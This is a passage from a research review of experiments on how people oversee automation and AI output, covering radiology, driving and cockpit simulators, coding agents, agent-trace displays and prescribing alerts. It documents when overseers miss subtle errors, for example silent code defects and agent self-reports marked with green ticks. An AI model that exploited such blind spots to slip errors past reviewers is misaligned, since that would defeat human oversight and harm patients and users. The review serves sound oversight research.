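Despite this overall gain, radiologists with AI support could still miss more of the cancers that the AI misses than radiologists working without it. Suppose there are 1,000 cancers and the AI flags 900 of them. The numbers in each row below are invented, but the totals match the detection rates in the trial.

| Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
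|---|---|---|
| 900 that the AI flags | 693 (77%) | 783 (87%) |
| 100 that the AI doesn't flag | 45 (45%) | 22 (22%) |
| All 1,000 | 738 (73.8%) | 805 (80.5%) |

In this example, radiologists find 90 more of the cancers that the AI flags and 23 fewer of the others. Detection of unflagged cancers halves, about as large a drop as in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, but screening as a whole is clearly better. The more cancers the AI flags, the less any loss among the rest affects the total. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) mentions a real example from pathology, in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

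The trial is evidence that AI can help with subtle cancers as well as obvious ones. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, detection rose from 60% to 71.1%, even though dense tissue makes cancers harder to see. A cancer that is subtle to a radiologist may be easy for the AI to detect, and once flagged it is no longer subtle. The cancers most likely to be missed are those that are hard for both to detect.

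Researchers could test whether radiologists overlook more of the cancers that an AI doesn't flag when they use it. They could run the AI on the mammograms of women screened without it, then compare how often radiologists found the unflagged cancers in those women and in women screened with the AI.

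## Simulator studies of people supervising vehicles and aircraft

Someone who supervises an automated car or aircraft watches an ongoing process, whereas a radiologist judges a fixed image. An error the supervisor misses at first may become easier to see, or it may cause harm before they notice it. Researchers study this supervision in simulators, where the automation can fail without hurting anyone.

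### Automated steering that fails silently

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, varied the severity of a failure and the load on the driver. Nineteen drivers supervised a simulated car that steered itself around a bend. A few seconds into each 15-second trial, the automation began to turn slightly too much or too little, and the car drifted towards the edge of the road without warning. The drivers had to keep the car on the road and could take control by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

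The researchers defined severity as the time the car would take to leave the road if nobody intervened. This ranged from 2.2 seconds, when the car went straight at the bend, to 19.5 seconds for the slowest drift. In half of the trials, drivers also listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button whenever they heard one of two target letters, and reported at the end how often they had heard each one. This task loaded memory and attention but let drivers keep their eyes on the road.

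The outcome was the safety margin, meaning how many seconds remained before the car would leave the road when the driver took over. The average margin T in the fitted model is

T = 0.33 + 0.36F − 0.10L − 0.01FL

where F is the time the car would take to leave the road after the failure, and L is 1 with the letter task and 0 without it. The last term is the interaction between load and severity. Calculating the margin for the four failures that drivers met repeatedly gives these results:

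| Time to leave the road (F) | Takeover without load, after | Margin left without load | Margin lost to load | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 0.12 s | 11% |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 0.15 s | 7% |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.17 s | 6% |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 0.20 s | 5% |

Load delayed drivers only slightly more on gradual drifts than on abrupt ones, and the delay on gradual drifts was a smaller share of the margin. A gradual drift is the subtler failure, at least at first, so the difference should have been far larger if load made subtle failures much harder to notice. As far as these averages show, load also did not slow every response by the same proportion. An 11% delay would have added about 0.6 seconds on the 9.6-second failure, three times the estimated delay.

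The interaction is uncertain, however. Its 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.03 seconds for each additional second of F. Load could therefore have lost people anywhere from 0.37 seconds more to 0.22 seconds less on the gradual 9.6-second failure than on the 2.2-second one. Since the main effect of load is only about 0.1 seconds (interval 0.01 to 0.19), the experiment can't rule out an interaction of similar size.

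Mole and colleagues also used the model to predict how often drivers would take over too late, with less than half a second left. Load raised the predicted share of late takeovers from about 0.5% to 1.5% for failures that gave drivers more than 4 seconds, and from 1.3% to 4.4% for a 2-second failure. Contrary to the claim about subtle errors, load did more harm in the abrupt failure. This is probably because abrupt failures leave so little time that a small delay uses up what remains.

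### Late responses and missed errors

This is not a direct refutation, because the drift grew more visible the longer the driver waited, and a gradual failure had often become obvious by the time the driver took over. A wrong warfarin dose never becomes easier to notice, and a physician who doesn't notice it within a few seconds will probably send it.

Takeover time also reflects the driver's decision about when to act. Drivers were told to keep the car within the road edges, so a driver who saw a slow drift immediately could reasonably let it continue for a while. In 14.4% of trials, the driver had not taken over by the end. The researchers treated these as responses that would have come later, which makes sense for a car that is still on the road. But if the drivers had been reviewing drafts at a fixed pace, some of these would have counted as misses.

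The drivers also knew what to expect. The steering went wrong to some degree in every trial, the road had no traffic, and each driver completed 192 trials. For these reasons, Mole and colleagues call their predictions a best case. They cite an estimate that people who don't expect to take over are about a second slower than those who have done it before. They calculate that an extra second would send the car out of its lane in more than 75% of failures on the typical rural and motorway bends they considered.

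The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a memory task doesn't greatly delay people's response to a slow fault they are expecting, but it provides little evidence about faults that stay faint until the overseer has moved on.

### Looking away from the road

A task that takes the driver's eyes off the road is a different kind of load. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, had 30 people supervise an automated car at 70 mph on a simulated motorway. In one drive they read out words from roadside signs, which kept them watching the road. In the other they also searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen. The automation switched itself off six times in each drive. Each time, the steering wheel moved very slightly and the dashboard display changed, but no alarm sounded.

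The drivers noticed all 360 failures. They took over after 1.49 seconds on average when they only had the signs to read, and after 2.18 seconds when they also had the touchscreen. Before a failure, about 75% of their fixations were on the road ahead with only the signs and 34% with the touchscreen as well, so part of the delay was presumably the time they took to look up.

Drivers also took over sooner when the failure was easier to see. When the car stopped steering on a curve, it visibly pointed the wrong way, and drivers took over after 1.52 seconds. On a straight road, where the car carried on almost as before, they took over after 2.41 seconds. The touchscreen did not slow drivers significantly more on straights than on curves, but with 30 drivers the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

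Drivers responded faster on curves, but 32 of the 50 times the car left its lane happened there. When steering fails, whatever makes the failure easy to see also tends to leave less time to correct it. The predictions by Mole and colleagues show the same trade-off. Errors in a doctor's draft involve no such trade-off, so results about road safety are a poor guide to which errors in text will be missed, even if the results about detection also apply to text.

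### Alarms that are easy to hear

Under enough load, people also miss obvious signals. In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016) asked 20 students to guide aircraft through a corridor on a simulated air traffic control screen, working out each new heading in their heads. The students heard a tone every few seconds. One in five was an octave higher than the rest and represented an alarm, which they had to report by pressing a button.

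When listening was their only task, the students missed 2% of the alarms, and 18 of the 20 missed none. They missed 28.8% while guiding one aircraft and 46.2% while guiding two. The number of other aircraft on the screen made no difference. People had missed only about 6% in an earlier version of the simulation that calculated the headings for them, so the mental arithmetic probably accounts for much of the load.

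The alarms were therefore obvious, yet load lowered detection by 44 percentage points, from 98% to 54%. The study had no fainter alarms for comparison. Load might have lowered detection of moderately faint alarms even more, but detection of very faint alarms could not have fallen by as many points because it would already have been low without load (the floor effect).

Measured sensitivity was lower with two aircraft than with one, but false alarms did not change significantly. The students' pupils were smaller just before the alarms they missed, which the researchers interpret as a sign of momentary lapses. Such lapses would explain why the students missed such obvious signals.

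Two features of the design make the figures hard to apply elsewhere. The second aircraft always arrived halfway through a scenario, so the measured effect of guiding two aircraft includes any effect of time on task. The students could also see a score that fell when they misdirected an aircraft or overlooked a visual warning, but not when they missed an alarm tone, so some may have decided that the tones mattered less. An overseer whose employer counts the drafts they approve, but not the errors they let through, has a similar incentive.

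### Failures that nobody expects

The drivers and the students had plenty of failures or alarms to practise on, but people overseeing a reliable system may see only one serious failure in months. Some experiments come closer to that rate.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people detected automation failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the more demanding version of the experiment, in which people steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. Their detection rate was well below the more than 70% that people achieved when they handled engine faults themselves. After about 20 minutes, detection was also substantially worse if the automation had been consistently reliable than if its reliability had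 varied.

Those sessions included repeated failures, but Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996) tested whether people would notice just one. Participants doing all three flight tasks were worse at detecting the single automation failure than at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control. Neither experiment compared subtle failures with obvious ones. Both results are consistent with complacency, and Gouraud and colleagues cite evidence that operators check the underlying information less often when automation is handling it. Checking less often would make them more likely to miss obvious faults as well as subtle ones.

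*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft moving onto the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 32% of these events. A companion analysis, *Predicting the unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009), reports that all the events were clearly visible, and that pilots could certainly have detected them if they had expected them and looked in the right place. Evidently, an event that is easy to see when someone looks for it isn't necessarily salient to someone who is busy flying.

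Expectation had a large effect on whether pilots noticed events outside the window. They missed 50% of these events when the event was the first or only surprise in the experiment, and 23% when there had already been one. For events on the instruments inside the cockpit, the miss rate was 41% in both cases. Expectation may not explain the whole difference outside the window, because the studies of first surprises more often used a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that shows the flight path as a tunnel. This display draws attention away from the window. Among first surprises outside, pilots missed 55% with it and 33% without it.

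The pooled data don't compare high and low workload, so Wickens and colleagues relied on a model for that comparison. In the model, a simulated eye moves around the cockpit. Where it moves depends on how salient each place is, how likely an event is there, how much the event would matter and how much effort it takes to look. The model counts an event as missed if the eye doesn't reach it within 7.5 seconds. Its predictions correlated reasonably well (0.73) with the observed miss rates, though over only six conditions.

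The model predicts that pilots monitoring a traffic display will miss 52% of surprising events outside, and 83% if they are also dealing with an engine failure. But the modellers represented the demands of the engine failure by narrowing the simulated pilot's field of view, which was almost certain to raise the miss rate. The prediction therefore illustrates how load could make pilots miss events, but it isn't evidence that this happens. It also doesn't show whether load would increase misses more for fainter events.

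### Wrong instructions in the cockpit

Simulator studies show how people supervise an ongoing process while doing other things and seeing the consequences as they happen. A driver who reacts late, for example, sees the car leave its lane. In this respect, the experiments are closer to supervising an AI agent as it acts than to approving finished drafts.

Nearly all the faults in these studies are physical, such as a drift, a tone or an aircraft on the runway. People can recognise them without checking a plausible statement against a fact recorded elsewhere. The main exception is a group of studies in the analysis by Hooey and colleagues, in which air traffic control sent pilots faulty instructions. Some were impossible, such as an order to climb to an altitude below the aircraft's current one. Others were possible but inappropriate, such as an order to turn onto a taxiway that another aircraft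 was using. The researchers describe the inappropriate instructions as subtler and requiring more thought to detect.

| Faulty instruction | Missed with text and voice | Missed with text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 44% | 54% | 10 points |
| Inappropriate | 50% | 85% | 35 points |

Pilots missed the two kinds of error at similar rates to begin with, and removing the voice increased misses more for the subtle kind, whether measured in percentage points, in log odds or as a ratio of misses. This pattern would fit the claim if removing the voice were a form of load, but pilots with text alone had one less chance to take in the instruction and not necessarily more to do. The figures also come from different studies, and the subtle errors may have differed from the impossible ones in how much they mattered. Even the impossible instructions were hardly obvious by this report's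 definition, since pilots missed 44% of them under the better conditions.

Some of the pilots also saw their route drawn on a map, which may have made it easier to compare the instruction with the situation around them. Pilots missed 75% of the inappropriate instructions with the map and 86% without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The map did not help them catch impossible instructions.

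## Experiments that vary how visible the AI's error is

Several recent experiments had people check text, code or advice from AI systems and varied how easy the errors were to see. None compared high and low workload, so they can't show whether load widens the gap in detection between subtle and obvious errors. They do show how often people miss subtle errors, and at what stage of checking they miss them.

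### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 participants each build six short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two and failed the automated checks in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

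One function had to calculate what each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. In the silent version, the code ignored refunds too, so a member who had paid $50 and been fully refunded would still show a total of $50. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. A participant could find the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, or by reading the line that handled refunds. In the visible version, the function returned an empty result, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

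Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. They left the other 43 in the code they handed over, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than trust the checks, but what they did often could not have exposed the defect.

| What happened to the silent defect | Cases |
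|---|---|
| No checking beyond the required checks | 6 |
| Only generic checking, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

Participants recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 cases where they had seen evidence that revealed it. Most of the misses came earlier, when participants never ran the test that would have exposed the defect, like a physician who rereads the warfarin draft carefully but doesn't open the chart.

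Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking. Spending longer on a task also didn't guarantee a fix. In another task, the code merged back-to-back classes in a timetable because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". Participants spent 8.7 minutes on that task and only one in 12 fixed the defect, compared with nine in 12 on the billing task, where they spent 6.1 minutes. Neither defect produced a failure signal, so the lack of one is only part of what makes an error subtle.

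The comparison with visible failures has two weaknesses. Participants could not accept a visible defect, because the checks had to pass before they could continue. The visible defects were also cruder errors, such as returning nothing, which people might well have noticed without a failed check. To measure how much a failed check helps people notice a defect, researchers would have to attach one to the refund defect and let participants continue despite it.

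AI agents show a similar gap when they monitor their own tools. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents treated 91.3% of explicit errors as a problem but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault.

### Whether an obvious error puts people on guard

An obvious error could help people catch subtle ones by reminding them that the system makes mistakes. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 cases came from only six people, and they call the result suggestive.

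Overall, participants fixed roughly 40% of silent defects, whether the defects came before or after the visible failure in the same round of three tasks. This doesn't rule out a warning effect, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

Feedback on missed defects may have helped more. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but the checks exposed the defect more often, and participants were better at recognising it. One participant, who had felt sure of all three solutions, began to suspect traps after learning that one had failed. Practice could also explain the improvement, since nobody did the second round without feedback.

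People don't seem to take an AI's failure on an easy task as an especially strong warning. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI that made errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of either easier or harder diagram tasks. More errors made people use it less, but errors on easier tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on harder ones. The experiment measured how often people used the AI, not how carefully they checked it.

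### Errors buried in an agent's record

An error can also be hard to find because it sits in a long record of everything the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps alongside screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

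In the first study, participants had the agent work on three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one of whom happened to be watching at the right moment.

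Every participant supervised three tasks at once, so the study can't show how much that load contributed. Participants did complain that the record was long and repetitive, and that it was hard to go back to something they had missed.

The second study tested three shorter summaries. Participants saw a finished answer and judged whether it was correct. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a short text that linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. A flowchart makes it easy to see that the agent visited the right website, but not that it misread the page.

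For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
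| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected fewer correct answers, not because they caught more errors. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. They also rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one. The new display made people who had missed an error more confident that there wasn't one. With 12 participants, these estimates are rough and don't rule out a moderate improvement in detection.

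The display's design may be part of the reason it didn't help people catch more errors. A green tick appeared beside each requirement that the agent's own record listed as complete, even if the record was wrong. The ticks helped people see more quickly that the agent's account was consistent, but gave them no independent way to test it. Showing the prescribed warfarin dose beside a draft would provide an independent check, because the dose comes from the patient's chart and not from the model that wrote the draft.

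According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the words a language model was unsure about made people agree with the AI more often but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. When the marks applied to relations instead of single words, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches.

### Errors that people can check by comparison

Some errors contradict something the overseer can already see, while others show up only when the overseer works through an example. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) offers a way to compare the two. In the study, 86 programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. Each participant saw a function, a description of what it should do and an assertion that might be wrong.

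The programmers caught 49% of the wrong assertions and mistakenly rejected 26% of the correct ones. They had trouble telling the two apart (d′ of about 0.6) and leaned towards accepting (criterion c of 0.33). Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases.

Results varied greatly between functions. The d′ values here are calculated from the reported rates, each based on only about 14 answers.

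| Function | Wrong assertion caught | Correct assertion rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that includes a check for whole numbers | 75% | 18% | 1.6 |
| Elements that two lists share | 10% | 8% | 0.1 |
| Matching brackets | 82% | 82% | 0.0 |

The wrong assertion for the whole-number function left out a requirement stated in the description, so programmers could find the error by comparing the assertion with the description point by point. The wrong assertion for the shared-elements function mishandled repeats. If one list is 1, 1, 2 and the other is 1, 4, the function should return a single 1, but the assertion requires two. The description doesn't directly contradict the assertion, and someone who doesn't try a list with repeats will probably accept it.

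For matching brackets, the high hit rate reflects only a readiness to reject, since programmers rejected the correct assertion just as often.

Adding a plain-language explanation of the assertion did not improve accuracy. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions made programmers more confident than no explanation did (an average rating of 4.25 versus 3.99).

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. Explanations generally made people rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. But when an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on the wrong answer than when there was no explanation. Both conflicting statements were on the screen for people to compare. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers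 contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so those questions may have differed in other ways.

Clickable sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on correct ones. Unlike a tick from the agent, a source lets people check the answer against something outside it.

### A system that gradually fails

In the heart sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, the number of wrong recommendations changed: 1 of the first 10, then 4, then 5, then all 10 in the block with mismatched sound and picture. The errors were all equally visible, because every recommendation was just the word "normal" or "abnormal".

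A participant could notice the decline by keeping track of disagreements with the AI, but only over many recordings. Someone who classifies 75% of recordings correctly without help, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about 3 recordings in the first block, 4 or 5 in the second, 5 in the third and 7 or 8 in the last. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, only 37.5% of participants said it had become less reliable.

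Many participants seem to have blamed themselves. Among those who gave their own answer first, confidence in that answer fell as the AI got worse, even though the answers were no less accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than trust in the AI did.

This was not foolish, given what they knew. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate. If that were still true, then whenever the AI disagreed with someone who is right 75% of the time, the chance that the AI was right would be

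(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 89%

Deferring to the AI is sensible at those odds. It becomes a mistake only once the AI has gotten worse, and an overseer who always defers has little reason to suspect that it has.

Schlicker and colleagues expected people to resist bad advice better if they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the opposite happened. People who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation at the start. Because there were only two possible answers, every wrong final answer agreed with the AI, so people who judged first sided with it 48% of the time and the others 35%.

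That is evidence against judging first as a dependable safeguard, but not good evidence that it does harm. Although the effect of the order differed significantly between blocks, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7, and the groups did not differ overall.

### Cases that nurses find easy on their own

Wrong advice can also lead people to misjudge cases they would otherwise get right. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the percentage risk of an emergency, with AI annotations on vital signs, or with both.

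Participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. For example, if they rated emergencies at 8 and other patients at 4 without AI, a 100% loss would remove that 4-point gap, and a 120% loss would leave them slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

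The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy without it. Participants consistently misjudged these cases when shown a misleading prediction. Adding annotations that highlighted relevant patient data made no significant difference. Annotations without a prediction had an effect similar to that of the misleading predictions, but weaker.

Morey and colleagues argue that the AI's predictions changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants weren't being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Concern ratings alone can't show whether this is right, because someone who gave up a correct first impression would produce the same rating as someone who never formed one. The heart sound experiment recorded first impressions and found that people sometimes give them up.

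### What "visible" means in each experiment

These experiments made errors more visible in quite different ways, and most of them changed the error at the same time.

| Experiment | What made an error more visible | Same error in each condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A failed check with a comment | No, the visible defects were cruder |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | A list of requirements and assumptions, linked to evidence | Yes |
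| Kaufman and Murali | A direct mismatch with the description | No |
| Kim and colleagues | A contradiction in the explanation | No |
| Schlicker and colleagues | More frequent errors, then mismatched sound and picture | No, but the recordings were of similar difficulty |
| Morey and colleagues | A prediction further from the patient's real condition | No, the patients differed |

The new display for Magentic-UI is the clearest case of researchers showing the same errors more visibly, but people caught no more of them. Kim and colleagues added sources to answers, which did help. Giving overseers independent evidence seems to matter more than displaying the AI's work prominently.

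The nursing cases also show that an error's salience depends on how it is measured. Nurses working alone do well on routine patients, so a wrong prediction about one should be an obvious error, but they often fail to reject it once they have seen it. Overseers judge cases with the AI's output in front of them, so researchers should measure salience under the same condition.

The fix rates in the coding experiment suggest which errors load would affect most. If load made programmers' criterion half a standard deviation stricter, the share who fix the refund defect would fall from 75% to about 57%, and the share who fix the timetable defect would fall from 8% to about 3%. If hurried programmers instead skipped half of the tests that expose these defects, the shares would fall to about 38% and 4%. Either way, most of the additional misses would come from the refund defect, because the fix rate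 for the timetable defect is already close to zero.

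## Experiments that vary the load on people checking AI

No published experiment seems to have varied both the load on people checking an AI's output and how much the AI's errors stood out. The driving experiment that varied both load and the severity of a failure comes close, but its drivers supervised steering and had no text or advice to check.

Research on clinicians suggests one reason for the gap. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies that used validated questionnaires to measure how AI tools affect workload or burnout. None used a validated measure of automation bias or of the work of verifying AI output, so the studies describe how hard clinicians feel they are working but not which errors they miss. The review left out studies that measured only diagnostic accuracy and so had no data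 on workload.

### An interruption, with and without an alert

The best substitute is the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. The researchers gave 120 senior medical students nine patient scenarios, each with a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine on each list was clearly unsafe for that patient. Sometimes the prescribing software warned about it, sometimes it didn't, and in a third condition there was no checking software. Students could look up any medicine in a built-in reference and could override warnings.

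An alert makes a subtle error obvious without changing the error itself. The researchers also varied two things that might add load. In some scenarios, they interrupted students with a dose calculation that required them to remember three pieces of information. Other scenarios were more complex, with 17 pieces of information and eight medicines instead of six pieces and three medicines. The table shows the share of unsafe medicines that students caught.

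| | Simple scenario | Simple, interrupted | Complex scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gave a correct alert | 92.5% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| No checking software | 54.2% | 45.2% | 51.7% |
| Software failed to give the alert | 20.8% | 20.7% | 25.0% |

The top two rows, taken alone, fit the claim. With the interruption, detection fell by 9 percentage points without software and by less than 1 point with an alert. The loss without software is also larger in log odds (0.36 against 0.10) and as a ratio of misses (1.20 against 1.09), so the pattern doesn't depend on the choice of scale. But the 9-point drop was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two drops has a standard error of about 8 points, so the true difference could easily be zero or twice the observed one.

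The bottom row goes against the claim. Errors that the software failed to flag were the hardest to catch, but the interruption did not change how often students caught them. This is partly a floor effect, but detection could still have fallen. If the interruption had made students' criterion half a standard deviation stricter, detection would have dropped from 21% to about 10%, a difference just about large enough for the experiment to pick up.

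The experiment is also limited because the interruption appeared only while a student was viewing drug information. The researchers excluded students from the interrupted condition if they never triggered it. In the condition without checking software, this removed 36 of the 120 students, who presumably hadn't opened the reference. The experiment therefore measured how an interruption affects someone who has already started checking. It couldn't measure whether busy people stop opening the reference, which is the more worrying possibility for a physician with forty drafts and a chart four clicks away.

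When the software was wrong, all but four students triggered the interruption, so nearly everyone had looked something up. Yet 79% missed the unsafe medicine. They had probably looked up a safe medicine that the software had falsely flagged, with a direct link to the drug information.

After the interruption, students could see their half-finished prescription on the screen and had plenty of time to resume it. The researchers suggest that this may be why the interruption did so little harm, and that more demanding competing tasks on a ward could have a different effect.

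Complexity had no significant effect on the number of unsafe medicines missed. The researchers concluded that it did not affect automation bias, and that the complex scenarios may not have been different enough from the simple ones. But without software, students left out a particular safe medicine in 3.3% of simple scenarios and 12.5% of complex ones, a significant increase. If these omissions count as false alarms, d′ is about 1.9 for simple scenarios and 1.2 for complex ones, even though the hit rate fell by only 2.5 points. More noise in people's own processing would produce this pattern, but so would forgetfulness, because a student who overlooked one of eight medicines while typing them in would leave the same record as one who had judged it unsafe.

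The students also relied too much on the software when nothing interrupted them, much as the volunteers searching mammograms had even though they had enough time. Many researchers had thought that automation bias occurred only when people were multitasking, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) had linked complacency to multitasking too.

### A deadline

Time pressure lasts for the whole decision, unlike a single interruption. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The estimates came from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half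 of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing needs. They recorded automation bias when an expert was right without the AI but wrong with it, and the AI was also wrong. This happened in about 7% of the estimates made with the AI. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

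Both results make sense if people average their own estimate with the AI's:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

Here w is the weight given to the AI, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for copying it. Earlier work cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people typically move about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice. General practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk. Suppose 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the pathologist correctly estimates 20%, and the AI estimates 60%. The final estimate is 36% with a weight of 0.4 and 40% with a weight of 0.5. Both are on the wrong side of 25%, so the count of automation bias is the same, but the higher weight increases the error from 16 points to 20.

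When the researchers fitted a model of this general form, the AI's estimate carried more weight under time pressure, but the experts' own first estimates still counted slightly more.

The finding that automation bias became no more frequent is weaker than it sounds. Seven per cent of 560 estimates is about 39 cases, roughly 20 with a time limit and 20 without, so an increase from 7% to 10% could easily have gone unnoticed. The experts also did worse alone when hurried, which would have left fewer correct answers for the AI to overturn. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate must have been higher among estimates where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right.

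It's less clear what the experiment implies about subtle and obvious errors. An AI estimate that is wrong by 40 points should be more conspicuous than one that is wrong by 10. If haste raises w by 0.1 for every image, it adds 4 points of error in the first case and only 1 in the second, so obvious errors would do more of the additional harm, contrary to the claim. But hurried pathologists may still recognise an absurd estimate and give it little weight, while accepting a plausible one. Researchers can't tell which happens from a model with a single weight for all of the AI's estimates, but they could find out by letting the weight vary with the distance between the AI's estimate and the expert's own.

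Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on it more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Results on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, are also mixed. A time limit made people stay closer to an AI's predictions of students' grades, but time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring in judgements of consumer prices.

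The AI also improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. So a hospital whose pathologists are always in a hurry could have good reason to use it, even if they follow it too closely when it's wrong.

### Extra work for every error flagged

Overseers may also let errors through because flagging one means more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,784 people recruited online. For each of ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, participants said whether a value supposedly extracted by an AI was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves, including some deliberate errors.

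Half of the participants only had to mark values as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right ones. The extra work made people catch fewer errors but also reject fewer correct values. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and this accuracy difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the participants.

Beck and colleagues present this as a harmful shortcut. In detection theory terms, it looks more like a stricter criterion, since misses rose while false alarms fell and overall accuracy did not suffer. Whether that is harmful depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. It may hardly matter for emissions data, but for a physician, rejecting fewer good drafts does not make up for sending out more wrong doses.

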